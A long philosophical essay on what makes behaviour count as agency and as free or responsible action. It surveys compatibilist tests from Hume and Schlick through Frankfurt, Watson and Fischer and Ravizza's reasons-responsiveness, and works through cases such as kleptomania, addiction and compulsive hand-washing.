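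A creature with only one goal is a problem for his condition. A parasite might want only to find a host, and pursue that goal round every obstacle. It would use its information only for that goal, so its behaviour would give us no sign that its beliefs and desires were separate. Yet it would be odd to deny that it was hunting merely because it had no other goals.

Other accounts require more of an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the essential property of an agent its ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways, and extends this definition to artificial systems. In *Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello treats a similar ability as a mark of mammals, which he describes as simulating possible plans before they act, and he ascribes a simpler, goal-directed kind of agency to other animals. Romeo presumably pictured himself on top of the wall before he climbed it,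 but James's frog may have simply kept swimming until it found the rim, without picturing anything. Tomasello's grades seem preferable because they allow the frog to count as an agent.

### Whether anything remains to be settled

Unlike all these thresholds, Helen Steward's is incompatible with determinism. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argued that an agent *settles* what its body will do, and that it can do so only if the matter is still open when it acts. In a deterministic world, a cat about to jump on the table would have nothing left to settle. Steward therefore went further than most incompatibilists and concluded that determinism would rule out all action, by cats as well as people. Besides the power to settle what its body will do, she required an agent to have a body it can move, some form of subjectivity, and at least rudimentary states such as wanting and perceiving.

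Part of her case is a complaint about causal theories. Wallace's *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental* connects this complaint with the problem of the disappearing agent. If a desire and a belief cause Romeo to climb, Romeo himself can seem to have nothing left to do. A compatibilist may answer that Romeo's climbing just is his desires and beliefs causing him to climb in the right way. Whether that answer is satisfying depends partly on whether anyone can say what the right way is, so the example of the climber on the rope still matters here.

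Brembs describes cockroaches that run from a puff of air at an angle nobody can predict exactly, which makes them harder to catch, and tethered fruit flies whose spontaneous turns have a structure that random noise does not explain. He thinks the brain controls this variability. This doesn't show that the cockroach settles anything in Steward's sense. A deterministic system can also be unpredictable, and Brembs says it is unknown whether the tiny disturbances that brains amplify are truly random. Even if the angle were truly random, that would mean only that nothing had fixed it in advance, while Steward's account requires the cockroach to fix it.

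If physicists established determinism tomorrow, Steward's view would require us to conclude that no dog has ever chased a ball, although dogs would look and behave exactly as before. She can rightly reply that we are more certain that dogs chase balls than anyone is that determinism is true. But if most people had to accept the physicists' result, they would surely give up a theory of agency before they denied that dogs chase balls.

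### Prediction as the test

Dennett approached agency from the observer's side. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to act rationally on both. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and we need not find any further inner fact that makes it so. He could point out that we seldom use any other method with each other. For example, we don't examine the nerves of a stranger at a bus stop before concluding that he wants to catch the bus.

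Flexibility matters because the more ways something has of reaching its ends, the more we gain by predicting its behaviour from those ends. A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. We can say that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes that the room is colder, but we could predict as much from its wiring. Dennett imagined someone saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and excluded the lectern because the ascription predicts nothing we didn't already expect. Burge was stricter. The review of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his remark that invoking such states where simpler explanations suffice "gains no empirical traction", and applies the point to thermostats and plants.

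Frankfurt's example of a boy who moves a spider's legs with strings raises a serious problem for Dennett. Suppose the boy becomes so skilled that he can walk the spider up to flies and round pebbles whenever a hungry spider would go. The intentional stance would then let us predict its movements as well as a free spider's, even though the boy controls them. Dennett could reply that we should take the stance towards boy and spider together, since our predictions about the spider alone would fail if the strings were cut. That seems right, but it means we need to know something about where the control comes from before we know what to take the stance towards.

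### Five cases compared

Some of the disagreement is about what to call agency. Moss reports that Okasha's concepts of agency range from one that counts anything whose motive force is internal to one that requires activity to express a prior mental intention. A concept from artificial intelligence falls in between and requires flexible responses to circumstances. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) warns that philosophers who start from intentional human action struggle to give a positive account of anything simpler. The views also differ about particular cases, two of which need explaining.

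A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs and then tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so it drifts towards food. It can reach food by many different paths with very little internal processing.

Sleepwalkers can open doors and avoid furniture. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove to his in-laws' house, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been asleep and acquitted him. The verdict concerned whether he was responsible, so philosophers can still ask whether he was an agent in some weaker sense when he drove the car.

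The table applies each view's conditions to the five cases, including some on which its author gave no verdict.

| View | Reflex | Spider walking | Bacterium | Thermostat | Sleepwalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard causal theory | No | No, if belief requires language | No | No | Yes, if beliefs and desires cause the movements in the right way |
| Frankfurt: guidance by the agent | No | Yes | Unclear; something compensates, but is it the bacterium? | No, unless a device can be an agent | Unclear; depends on who or what is guiding |
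| Burge: coordinated behaviour of the whole organism | No | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Dretske: learned control by what a state indicates | No | Only so far as learning shaped it | No | No | Probably, where learned skills are in control |
| Carruthers: separate beliefs and desires | No | Yes, if the spider has them | No | No | Yes, if they are in control |
| Steward: settling what one's body does | No | Probably | Doubtful | No | Unclear |
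| Dennett: the intentional stance | No; a simpler explanation does as well | Yes | Yes, minimally | Barely | Yes, for as long as the predictions work |

Parks, the sleepwalker, is the clearest example of how someone could be an agent without being free. Most of these views could count him as driving, but none implies that he deserved punishment for where he drove.

None of the seven accounts requires an agent to give up an end when it is no longer worth having. Frankfurt requires a readiness to correct movements, and Dretske requires a history of learning. Steward requires that a cat be able to stay off the table, but not that it consider whether getting onto the table is worth the trouble. The argument from insensitivity can therefore show that a behaviour involves no agency only if the behaviour is rigid about means, and in more situations than a single unlucky encounter with a pane of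 glass.

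## Compulsion and the first compatibilist tests

A kleptomaniac who slips a scarf into her bag is certainly acting. She waits until the shop assistant looks away, and would wait longer if he turned round. Yet most people hesitate to say that she steals freely, because they suspect she would take the scarf however good her reasons for leaving it. That would make her motive a *compulsion*, which produces behaviour whether or not the person has, or sees, good reason to do otherwise. Compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, need a test that distinguishes her from an ordinary thief.

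### Doing otherwise if one had chosen to

Hobbes's account of freedom, as doing what one wants without obstacles, covers only what a person actually does. Incompatibilists object that a free person must also be able to do something else. David Hume's definition of liberty allowed for this: "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Later compatibilists turned the idea into what became known as the conditional analysis:

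*A person could have done otherwise if and only if she would have done otherwise had she so willed.*

The analysis concerns what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, so someone in a deterministic world could easily satisfy it. In ordinary cases, it also sensibly distinguishes a prisoner, who would still be in her cell if she had chosen to leave, from her visitor, who would have left.

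Lehrer (1968), in *Cans without Ifs*, gave a counterexample. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to these, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to choose one. Three things are then true of him:

1. He would have taken a red ball if he had chosen to.
2. He could have taken one only if he had chosen to.
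3. He did not choose to.

The second and third statements imply that he could not have taken a red ball. If all three can be true together, the first can be true of someone who could not have done otherwise, and the analysis fails.

Bruce Aune had already objected that an argument of this form begs the question. Anyone who accepts the analysis takes statement 1 to *mean* that he could have taken a ball, and so will deny that the three are consistent. Aune pointed out that the same method would refute the definition of a brother as a male sibling, by supposing that someone is a male sibling and an only child, and that no only child is a brother. Lehrer replied that, logically, failing to choose an act might have any effect, including the loss of the power to perform it. A demon might have put a device in his brain that paralyses him whenever he fails to choose.

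The demon example may not persuade anyone who shares Aune's suspicion, but the sugar balls example should, because phobias are familiar. Aune also argued that choosing is not a voluntary action, so being unable to choose something is not obviously a limit on freedom. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes that hard to accept. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to.

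Under the conditional analysis, a person acts freely if her actions depend on her choices, whatever those choices depend on. The woman who turns her useless key every night therefore counts as acting freely, provided that she would have left the lock alone if she had decided to.

Incompatibilists can argue that in a deterministic world nobody could have chosen differently, given the actual past, so perhaps everyone is in Danielle's position. Gary Watson, in his introduction to the 1982 collection *Free Will*, calls such reasoning a hasty induction from a few sketchy cases. Explanations in terms of phobias are probably not strictly deterministic, and even if they were, that is probably not why we excuse people who have phobias. If the black puppy bit her, someone with an ordinary preference for black dogs would take the blond one, but Danielle would not. That difference would remain even if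 determinism were true.

### Whether punishment would work

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, thought the whole problem came from confusing two kinds of law. A statute against theft tells people what to do, and may compel those who would rather steal. A psychological law only describes what people do, so it compels nobody. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, reconstructs the test of responsibility that Schlick proposed in *Problems of Ethics* (1930):

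*A person is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment could improve the motives that led to it.*

P. H. Nowell-Smith defended a similar view in 1948. The test handles some excuses well. A fine may slow down a driver who enjoys speed, but it will not slow one whose foot jammed on the accelerator during a seizure. The test would also excuse a kleptomaniac whom no penalty could deter. Unlike the conditional analysis, it considers whether behaviour responds to something beyond the person's own choice.

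But punishing a dog for stealing its owner's lunch may well stop it doing so again, and we don't usually hold dogs morally responsible. Campbell adds that we blame people who are long dead, whom punishment can no longer affect. We also tend to blame a criminal less if he had a brutal upbringing, though he may be as easy to reform as anyone else. And we might penalise a sincere but muddled man to stop him doing harm, while admiring him for suffering in what he takes to be a good cause. A defender of Schlick could say that the dead were responsible because punishment would have worked on them while they were alive. Campbell thinks this would abandon Schlick's central idea that responsibility matters because it lets us influence future conduct.

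Campbell says we excuse the dog because we regard its theft as one more link in a chain of causes. A compatibilist can offer a better explanation, which is that the dog leaves the next lunch alone because of what happened last time and need not understand that the food belongs to someone else. Rewards can even alter the size of an animal's reflexes, so a response to reward doesn't show that anyone saw a reason for the behaviour.

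In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson drew attention to attitudes that Schlick's test leaves out, such as resentment and gratitude. We feel these because we care whether people's actions express goodwill or contempt. Towards someone we consider incapable of ordinary relationships, we tend to adopt what Strawson called an objective attitude and think about treatment and consequences, which is in effect how Schlick approached everybody.

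### Ayer's kleptomaniac

In *Freedom and Necessity*, Ayer distinguished the kleptomaniac from the ordinary thief by whether their deliberation affects what they do. The kleptomaniac either does not deliberate about whether to steal or does so without effect: "Whatever he resolved to do, he would steal all the same." An ordinary thief who resolved not to steal could carry out his resolution. Ayer concluded that a person could have acted otherwise if three conditions hold: he would have acted otherwise had he so chosen, his action was voluntary in the way the kleptomaniac's is not, and nobody compelled him to choose as he did.

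The kleptomaniac who resolves not to steal and steals anyway already fails the first condition. The second condition is useful mainly for people who don't deliberate at all. Ayer's example is someone so far under another's influence that he obeys without deciding to. But a man who puts on his left shoe first doesn't decide to either, and nothing constrains him. The difference must be that deliberating would change which shoe he put on first but not whether the other man obeyed. The deliberation also has to be about whether to act, because a kleptomaniac may deliberate quite effectively about when the shop assistant will look away.

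Even with these repairs, the test fails if an urge controls the deliberation. A drinker might decide each evening whether to open a bottle. He would leave it shut if he decided to, but by six o'clock he always concludes that the day has been hard enough to justify a drink. In a later paper, Watson described desires that affect a person's judgement for as long as they last, so that he thinks their object worthwhile only while he wants it. Whether the drinker opens the bottle depends entirely on his deliberation, which no reason against drinking influences.

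### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, turned to people's attitudes towards their own desires. Wanting to take a drug is a *first-order desire*. Wanting to have, or not to have, such a desire is a *second-order desire*. Frankfurt used "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting it to become his will and move him to take the drug. Someone who does want a particular desire to be her will has a *second-order volition*, and Frankfurt held that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons.

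Frankfurt imagined addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom inevitably take the drug. The *unwilling addict* wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He always loses the struggle. Frankfurt thought such a man can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, even though the desire is in his own head. The *wanton* has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires and reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt counted as wantons all non-human animals with desires and all very young children. The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

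Frankfurt defines freedom of action as being free to do what one wants, and freedom of the will as being free to have the will one wants. On these definitions, none of the addicts has free will. The unwilling addict does not have the will he wants, and the wanton wants no particular will. The willing addict has the will he wants, but would have had it whether he wanted it or not. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because the craving moves him partly because he is addicted and partly because he wants it to. Even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict, both of them could be fully responsible, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment can each be fully responsible for its coming on.

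The theory explains why we want free will and why we doubt that animals have it. It is less clear why a second-order desire should represent what the person really wants. Her second-order desires may conflict, and she may form third-order desires about them. Frankfurt thought the series could end non-arbitrarily once a person commits herself decisively to one desire, leaving no further question for her to ask.

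### Watson on wanting and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thought this answer gave up the theory. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, and not care which of them won. Adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. If decisive commitment gives one of them special standing, the order of the desire does not matter. He also argued that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worthwhile, rather than which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

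Watson therefore distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything to be said for doing so. On Watson's account, a person's *values* are the principles and ends that she would say, calmly and without self-deception, define a good and defensible life. Combined with her factual beliefs, they produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of whatever moves her to act. She acts freely when her values determine what she does, and unfreely when her own motives prevent her from doing what she values most.

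On this account, a kleptomaniac is unfree because her desires to steal operate more or less independently of her values. Watson noted that those desires might arise at random, in which case determinism would have nothing to do with her lack of freedom. He also saw that a motive independent of a person's values can feel like conscience. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wicked may still recoil from it and feel guilty years after she has stopped thinking it is wrong.

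By the time of his 1982 introduction, Watson doubted his own account as well as Frankfurt's. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* want the lives the state has conditioned them to want, and they approve of wanting them. Their motives match their values perfectly, but many readers would say they are less free than someone who fights a craving and sometimes loses.

### An urge that one endorses and cannot change

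Suppose a woman has an urge to run ten miles every morning, and nothing can remove the urge or hold it back. She loves running, thinks it is an excellent way to live, and would keep the urge even if she could give it up. This morning she happens to have no reason to stay at home. Is she running freely?

According to *endorsement theories*, such as Frankfurt's and Watson's, whether she runs freely depends on how her action fits with her higher-order desires or her values. It fits them perfectly, so these theories support the conclusion that she runs freely. *Sensitivity theories* require that whatever produces her behaviour respond to reasons. She would still go running on a morning when her son was seriously ill, so a sensitivity theorist may conclude that she has no control over her urge to run and merely happens to approve of it.

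An endorsement theorist can reply that the other morning is irrelevant. In Frankfurt's 1969 example, Jones seemed guilty because he shot Smith for reasons of his own, although Black would have stopped him from doing otherwise. But Black did nothing, whereas the runner's urge may be what gets her out of the door. If the urge alone moves her, her approval has no effect on what she does, and it is difficult to see how it could make her free. If her approval moves her, and the urge would do so only if her approval didn't, many sensitivity theorists can agree that she runs freely. Fischer and Ravizza, for instance, examine the process that actually leads to the action. So the theories can agree about some unalterable urges, but they disagree if her approval is what moves her and is itself unalterable, so that she would go on approving even if she learned that the running was killing her.

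Frankfurt's later revisions do not resolve this disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, he proposed in 1987 that a person identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed higher-order volition in favour of it and judges that further thought would not change her mind. An addict who has given up resisting could meet that condition, so in 1994 Frankfurt added that identification must be active. This requirement excludes the resigned addict but not the enthusiastic runner. He later accepted that a person could be responsible for acting on a character that a manipulator had given her, since circumstances outside our control shape everyone's character.

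Frankfurt's answer to the worry about manipulation is reasonable about origins, but the runner's difficulty would be the same whatever had caused her urge, because nothing she could learn now would affect what she does. Endorsement still matters, since a woman who loved every mile would live a very different life from one who dreaded them. But it seems to show whether the running expresses who she is, rather than whether she controls it.

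### Could not resist, or did not resist

We can stipulate that an imaginary runner's urge is irresistible, but with a real person we usually see only that she gave in. Watson warned in a footnote to "Free Agency" that his distinction between wanting and valuing couldn't settle such cases. Someone who takes a second slice of cake against her better judgement also acts on a desire that conflicts with her values, but few people would say she was compelled.

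Watson took up the problem in "Skepticism about Weakness of Will" (1977), using the example of a woman who takes a drink. If she is *reckless*, she thinks the drink is worth the consequences. If she is *weak* or *compulsive*, she drinks though she judges that she shouldn't. The common view is that the weak woman could have resisted and the compulsive woman could not. Watson asked why, if the weak woman could have resisted, she didn't. If she chose not to, she seems to have changed her mind about what was best, which would make her more like the reckless woman. If she made too little effort, perhaps she thought that resisting wasn't worth more effort, which is also a change of mind. Or perhaps she misjudged the effort needed, but then her fault was a mistake about her own desire, not weakness. The remaining explanation is that she was unable to resist.

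This argument has a gap, because a person may think she ought to try harder and still not do so. That failure might itself be a case of weakness, without any change of mind. Watson would ask what explains this second failure, and he found "she just didn't" inadequate as an explanation.

Being unable to do the better thing is also different from being compelled to do one particular worse thing. *Weakness of the Will*, an encyclopedia article that sets out Watson's argument, describes a dieter, Bob, who thinks he should order a salad but orders a steak. Even if he was unable to order the salad, he may have been able to order a hamburger instead.

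Watson concluded that weak people lack certain *normal* capacities for self-control that they ought to have developed, while compulsive desires are too strong even for someone who has those capacities. Two sentries might abandon their posts to lie down, one after a single night without sleep and the other after five. On Watson's view, it might be true that neither could have held out any longer. We would blame the first because we expect a sentry to manage one night. If this is right, calling a desire irresistible partly expresses a standard we expect people to meet, and we can't tell whether a desire is irresistible by examining the desire alone.

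In 2003, Michael Smith defended the idea that the weak person could have resisted. In his view, to establish this we have to ask whether she would resist across a range of similar situations, not just whether she puts down the glass in one. Her response to a policeman walking in, for example, would not settle the question. If she would put the glass down for him, her desire is not irresistible in all circumstances, but his arrival gives her a powerful new motive that may enable her to do things she could not have done a minute earlier. If she would keep drinking, she might be unable to stop, or she might be reckless and not mind being arrested. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to vary her reasons for stopping and find out in each case whether she had recognised the reason before she failed to act on it.

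## Responsiveness to reasons as the test of control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza base a theory of responsibility on this kind of test. They apply it to the process that actually led to a person's action, which they call the *mechanism*, rather than to the person as a whole. The mechanism might be deliberation, a habit or an overwhelming urge. They ask what would have happened if the person's reasons had been different but the same mechanism had still been at work.

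### Why the test applies to mechanisms

The restriction comes from Frankfurt's example of Jones, who shoots Smith on his own initiative while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones would have fired for the same reasons without Black, so Frankfurt thought it would be "quite gratuitous" to give Black's presence any weight in judging Jones (quoted in Fischer, 2012, *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*).

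Suppose we test whether Jones responds to reasons. He wants revenge on Smith for a burglary. If he had learned that somebody else did it, he would have begun to lower the gun, Black would have taken over, and Jones would have shot Smith anyway. The same would happen with any other reason not to shoot. So if we ask what *Jones* would have done, he looks no more responsive than a man with an irresistible urge to shoot. Yet his deliberation was responsive to reasons, and would have led him to lower the gun if Black had not intervened. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza say that ordinary practical reasoning operates in the actual case, whereas a different mechanism, Black's manipulation, would operate in the alternative. To learn whether the actual shooting was responsive to reasons, we have to keep the actual mechanism in place while we vary the reasons.

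They call the control that Jones has *guidance control*. In *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), they contrast it with *regulative control*, which involves alternative possibilities. The two usually go together, but a learner in a dual-control car can have guidance control without regulative control. Suppose she turns right at a junction, and her instructor, who wants her to turn right, leaves his own wheel alone. He would have used it if she had tried to go left. She steered the car, even though it would have turned right whatever she did.

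In Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control, the weaker kind of control, which determinism leaves intact. He calls this position *semicompatibilism*. One of its attractions, as Cyr explains in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, is that our status as responsible agents doesn't depend on what physicists discover about determinism. But semicompatibilists have to explain why extreme manipulation excuses people if determinism does not.

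Critics doubt that Black leaves Jones without alternatives. If nothing determines Jones's decision until he makes it, he can at least begin to decide against shooting before Black stops him. If something does determine it, calling him responsible seems to assume what compatibilists have to prove. Fischer replies with a version in which Black wants Jones to vote for Obama. The world is deterministic, but we leave open whether determinism by itself removes alternatives. Jones's raised left eyebrow reliably shows that he will choose Obama, and his raised right eyebrow that he will choose Romney. Black sees the left eyebrow go up and does not intervene. If the right one had gone up, his device would have made Jones choose Obama. Fischer claims that Black's readiness and determinism together leave Jones unable to choose Romney, although nothing Black does explains Jones's vote.

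Randolph Clarke objects that Black only stands by, whereas in a deterministic world the process that produces an action also prevents any other. Fischer answers that being deterministic is a property of the process and doesn't help to explain why Jones voted as he did. He seems right about explanation, since nobody would explain a vote for Obama by saying that determinism is true. But an incompatibilist can agree that a lack of alternatives is no excuse in itself and still think that determination by the distant past is one, and Frankfurt's examples can't settle that disagreement.

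### How much responsiveness is enough

A mechanism is *strongly* reasons-responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and act on it. This is too strict a condition for responsibility, because it would excuse everyone who acts out of weakness of will. For example, it would excuse a student who goes to the cinema the night before an exam, knowing she ought to stay at home, because she has a sufficient reason to stay and doesn't act on it.

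*Weak* responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. The student meets this condition if she would have stayed at home had the ticket cost a month's rent. But so does a man who pushes strangers into a canal and refrains only when the stranger's name is Agnes, because only then can he see that it is wrong.

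Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on something in between, *moderate* reasons-responsiveness, which sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state its two parts precisely. Slightly simplified, they are:

- *Regular receptivity.* With the same kind of mechanism at work, the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a range of possible situations. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral.
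- *Weak reactivity.* In at least one possible situation with the same kind of mechanism at work, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and would do otherwise for that reason.

Cyr notes that the possible situations must have the same laws of nature as ours, so we can't give the hand-washer or the kleptomaniac a different sort of brain and ask what she would do then.

Requiring regular receptivity excludes the man at the canal. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate why a pattern is needed with someone who pays 50 dollars to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose he would recognise that five million dollars was too much but not that six million was, and could give no explanation that made sense of this. They think we should conclude that he isn't responsible for buying the ticket. Requiring receptivity to some moral reasons excludes creatures that respond only to things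 like food, danger and punishment. The dog that steals its owner's lunch is therefore excused, which was not possible under Schlick's test.

A person's pattern of recognising reasons need not be perfect, since everyone makes mistakes, but Todd and Tognazzini argue that this allowance counts some people as responsible who are not. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours as one. He recognises reasons well in general, and he would refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. So his mechanism seems to be moderately responsive, which would make him responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If we call his pattern too strange to count, we must wrongly conclude that he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica, even if he saw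 that it would hurt her and did it anyway.

One might reply that nobody could be like Tony, just as nobody could see why it is wrong to break a promise to Jim but be unable to see why it is wrong to break one to Jill. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible, but they point out that Tony could instead be unable to see pain as a reason at all, and slap you when your pain is the only reason not to. Finally, they suggest requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that was actually there. This seems a sensible repair, since someone's responsiveness to reasons in general may be irrelevant to whether she could respond to the one she ignored.

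### Six reasons to do something else

An invented example shows how the two parts of moderate responsiveness work together. A commuter sets off for her usual train. A woman with a hand-washing compulsion goes to the sink for the tenth time this morning. A beetle running one of Mayr's closed programs drags a seed to its burrow. The table puts each in six situations where there is good reason to do something else. The first word in each cell shows whether she or it would recognise the reason, and the second shows whether she or it would act on it.

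| Good reason to do otherwise | Commuter | Hand-washer | Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would achieve nothing (the office is shut; her hands are clean; the burrow is full) | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no |
| It would do harm (she has a fever; her skin is bleeding; the seed is mouldy) | Yes / no | Yes / no | No / no |
| There is something better to do (a friend offers a lift; her breakfast is getting cold; a bigger seed lies nearby) | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no |
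| It would wrong someone (she promised to wait for a neighbour's parcel; she promised her husband to stop; the seed is another beetle's) | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no |
| Someone needs help (a man has fallen in the street; her son has cut his knee; another beetle is stuck on its back) | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no |
| There is a fire (at the station; in the bathroom; at the burrow) | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / no |
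| **Reasons recognised / acted on** | **6 / 5** | **6 / 1** | **0 / 0** |

The counting is only an illustration. Fischer and Ravizza's definition concerns patterns across all possible situations, of which these six are a tiny sample, and it includes no score or pass mark.

The beetle may well turn back from the fire, but it still scores zero in that row because a built-in response to heat would turn it round, and it would not recognise the heat as a reason to abandon the seed. Another beetle's property or trouble may not give a beetle any reason at all. In that case there are fewer reasons for the beetle to recognise, but it still recognises none of them. The zeros imply that the beetle is not responsible for dragging the seed, but it could still be the one dragging it. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, defends a theory of this kind and treats agency as a continuum,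 from basic voluntary control up to actions that merit moral evaluation. Beetles could have a place near the bottom of such a continuum.

The commuter passes easily, even though she goes to work with a fever against her better judgement, because weak reactivity requires only one success. More surprisingly, the hand-washer may also pass. She recognises all six reasons, including two moral ones, and would act on one of them by leaving the sink if the bathroom was on fire (the last row). If the same mechanism would be at work in that case, she has guidance control over her washing, but she would have none if she would have stayed at the sink even then.

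### Whether reactivity is all of a piece

Fischer and Ravizza accept a single success because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to every such reason. The hand-washer can evidently leave the sink. If she would leave it for a fire, perhaps she could also leave it for her son's knee, but doesn't.

Alfred Mele's counterexample makes it hard to believe that a person is responsible for an action just because he recognises the reasons against it and would act on at least one of them. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has said or offered, and he misses his daughter's wedding. If the house had been on fire that day, he would have gone out, because he is even more afraid of fires, and he would then have attended the wedding. He recognises the reasons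 for going and would act on one of them, so it seems to follow that he is responsible for missing the wedding.

Fischer and Ravizza accept this conclusion. Fred's urge to stay indoors is strong but not irresistible, and they want to distinguish him from a person whose urge is irresistible, or whose brain someone else is controlling. But they add that a person can be responsible for an act without being blameworthy for it, as when the act is morally neutral. They would not blame Fred for staying at home.

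That verdict is humane, but if the strength of Fred's fear is why we should not blame him, a theory of blame will need the degrees of control that their theory of responsibility left out. It is also doubtful that the fire shows what he could have done for his daughter. Like the policeman who walks in on the drinker, the fire may give him a new motive, one that gets him through the door when love for her, however strong, would not.

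In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was willing to require more reactivity. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness", with reasons as drastic as a fire in the outer spheres. Reacting to a reason in those spheres would not necessarily show that an agent was responsive enough to be responsible. He did not try to say where the borders were.

David Brink and Dana Nelkin also demanded more in a 2013 essay on fairness and responsibility, arguing that we may blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. A person who can see what she ought to do, but could bring herself to do it only in some extreme emergency, has hardly had that opportunity. On a view like theirs, the standard for acting on reasons should be closer to the standard for recognising them, and both abilities come in degrees. The hand-washer would then have a strong excuse, and the commuter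 would not. The view doesn't clearly excuse or condemn some people in between. That is awkward for a jury, which must convict or acquit, but the view fits the cases better than a rule that depends on how someone would act in one imaginary fire.

### Mechanisms or whole agents

Fischer and Ravizza could have replied to Mele that a different mechanism would be at work in the fire, so Fred's fear of burning would be no evidence about his fear of going out. But that reply requires knowing when two mechanisms are the same, and in *Replies* they concede that they "do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on classifications that seem natural and invite readers to check that they have been consistent.

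How we classify the mechanism can determine whether an agent passes the test. If the hand-washer acts from her practical reasoning, the mechanism responds to many ordinary reasons. If she acts from her fear of contamination, it may respond only to a fire. If the mechanism is her fear of contamination in the absence of a fire, it responds to nothing, because any situation with a fire would involve a different mechanism. The last description is rigged to produce that result, but there is a real question about which of the other two to use, and habits raise a milder form of the same difficulty.

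Michael McKenna argued in 2013 that reasons-responsive theories should be about agents, because it is people who notice and weigh reasons. But Jones then needs separate treatment, because he would have shot Smith whatever his reasons. One possibility is that Black would only interfere with the exercise of an ability that Jones still has. A strong swimmer can still swim a mile even when a lifeguard is ready to drag her out after the first stroke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, who reason in roughly this way. They judge Jones's abilities only by situations in which nothing interferes with whatever underlies them, and they conclude that he could have done otherwise. McKenna accepts Frankfurt's lesson that Jones could not have done otherwise, so he has to show that Jones responds to reasons even though he had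 no alternative.

The hand-washer remains a difficult case when we move from mechanisms to agents. She may hold down a job, keep most of her promises and change her mind when people argue with her. If we ask whether *she* responds to reasons, she plainly does. To get the right answer, we have to ask whether she responds to reasons about washing her hands. But dividing up her abilities this way leaves us with many of the same choices we faced with mechanisms.

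### Reasons that were not there

Carolina Sartorio thinks that testing responsiveness modally, by imagining other situations, conflicts with the lesson of Frankfurt's cases. If Black doesn't matter because he affects only what would have happened, it is puzzling that so much should depend on what a mechanism *would* have done. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) sets out her example. Frank shoots his enemy Furt in revenge. He would have refrained if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy from the same motive, but would have fired even if he had known that his enemy had five such children. Neither victim has any such children. The same thoughts and desires could lead to both shots, yet only Frank responds to reasons.

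Fischer replies that other possible situations matter only because they help us describe the process that actually took place. We work out that a glass is fragile by considering what would happen if someone dropped it, but it is already fragile while it sits on the shelf.

Sartorio looks for the difference in the actual causes of the action. Frank shoots because he wants revenge and because certain reasons against shooting are absent, such as children who need their father. Their absence doesn't help to cause Insensitive Frank's shot, since he would have fired anyway. On her account, an agent is sensitive to reasons when a suitable combination of reasons and absences of reasons causes the action. The two people who locked their doors every night therefore acted from different causes even while both locks still worked, since only the first turned his key partly because nothing was wrong with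 the lock.

Once we allow absences to be causes, an event has a great many causes. In the article's example, somebody stays at home for the weekend because there are no interesting films to see, but also because no brutal intruders are driving her out. The article finds no good way to count the missing films as a cause and discount the missing intruders. Its own solution keeps the modal test and borrows David Lewis's idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. In Frank's case, this might mean that if we know he would have held his fire on hearing about dependent children, and he fired, we can infer that he had not heard of any.

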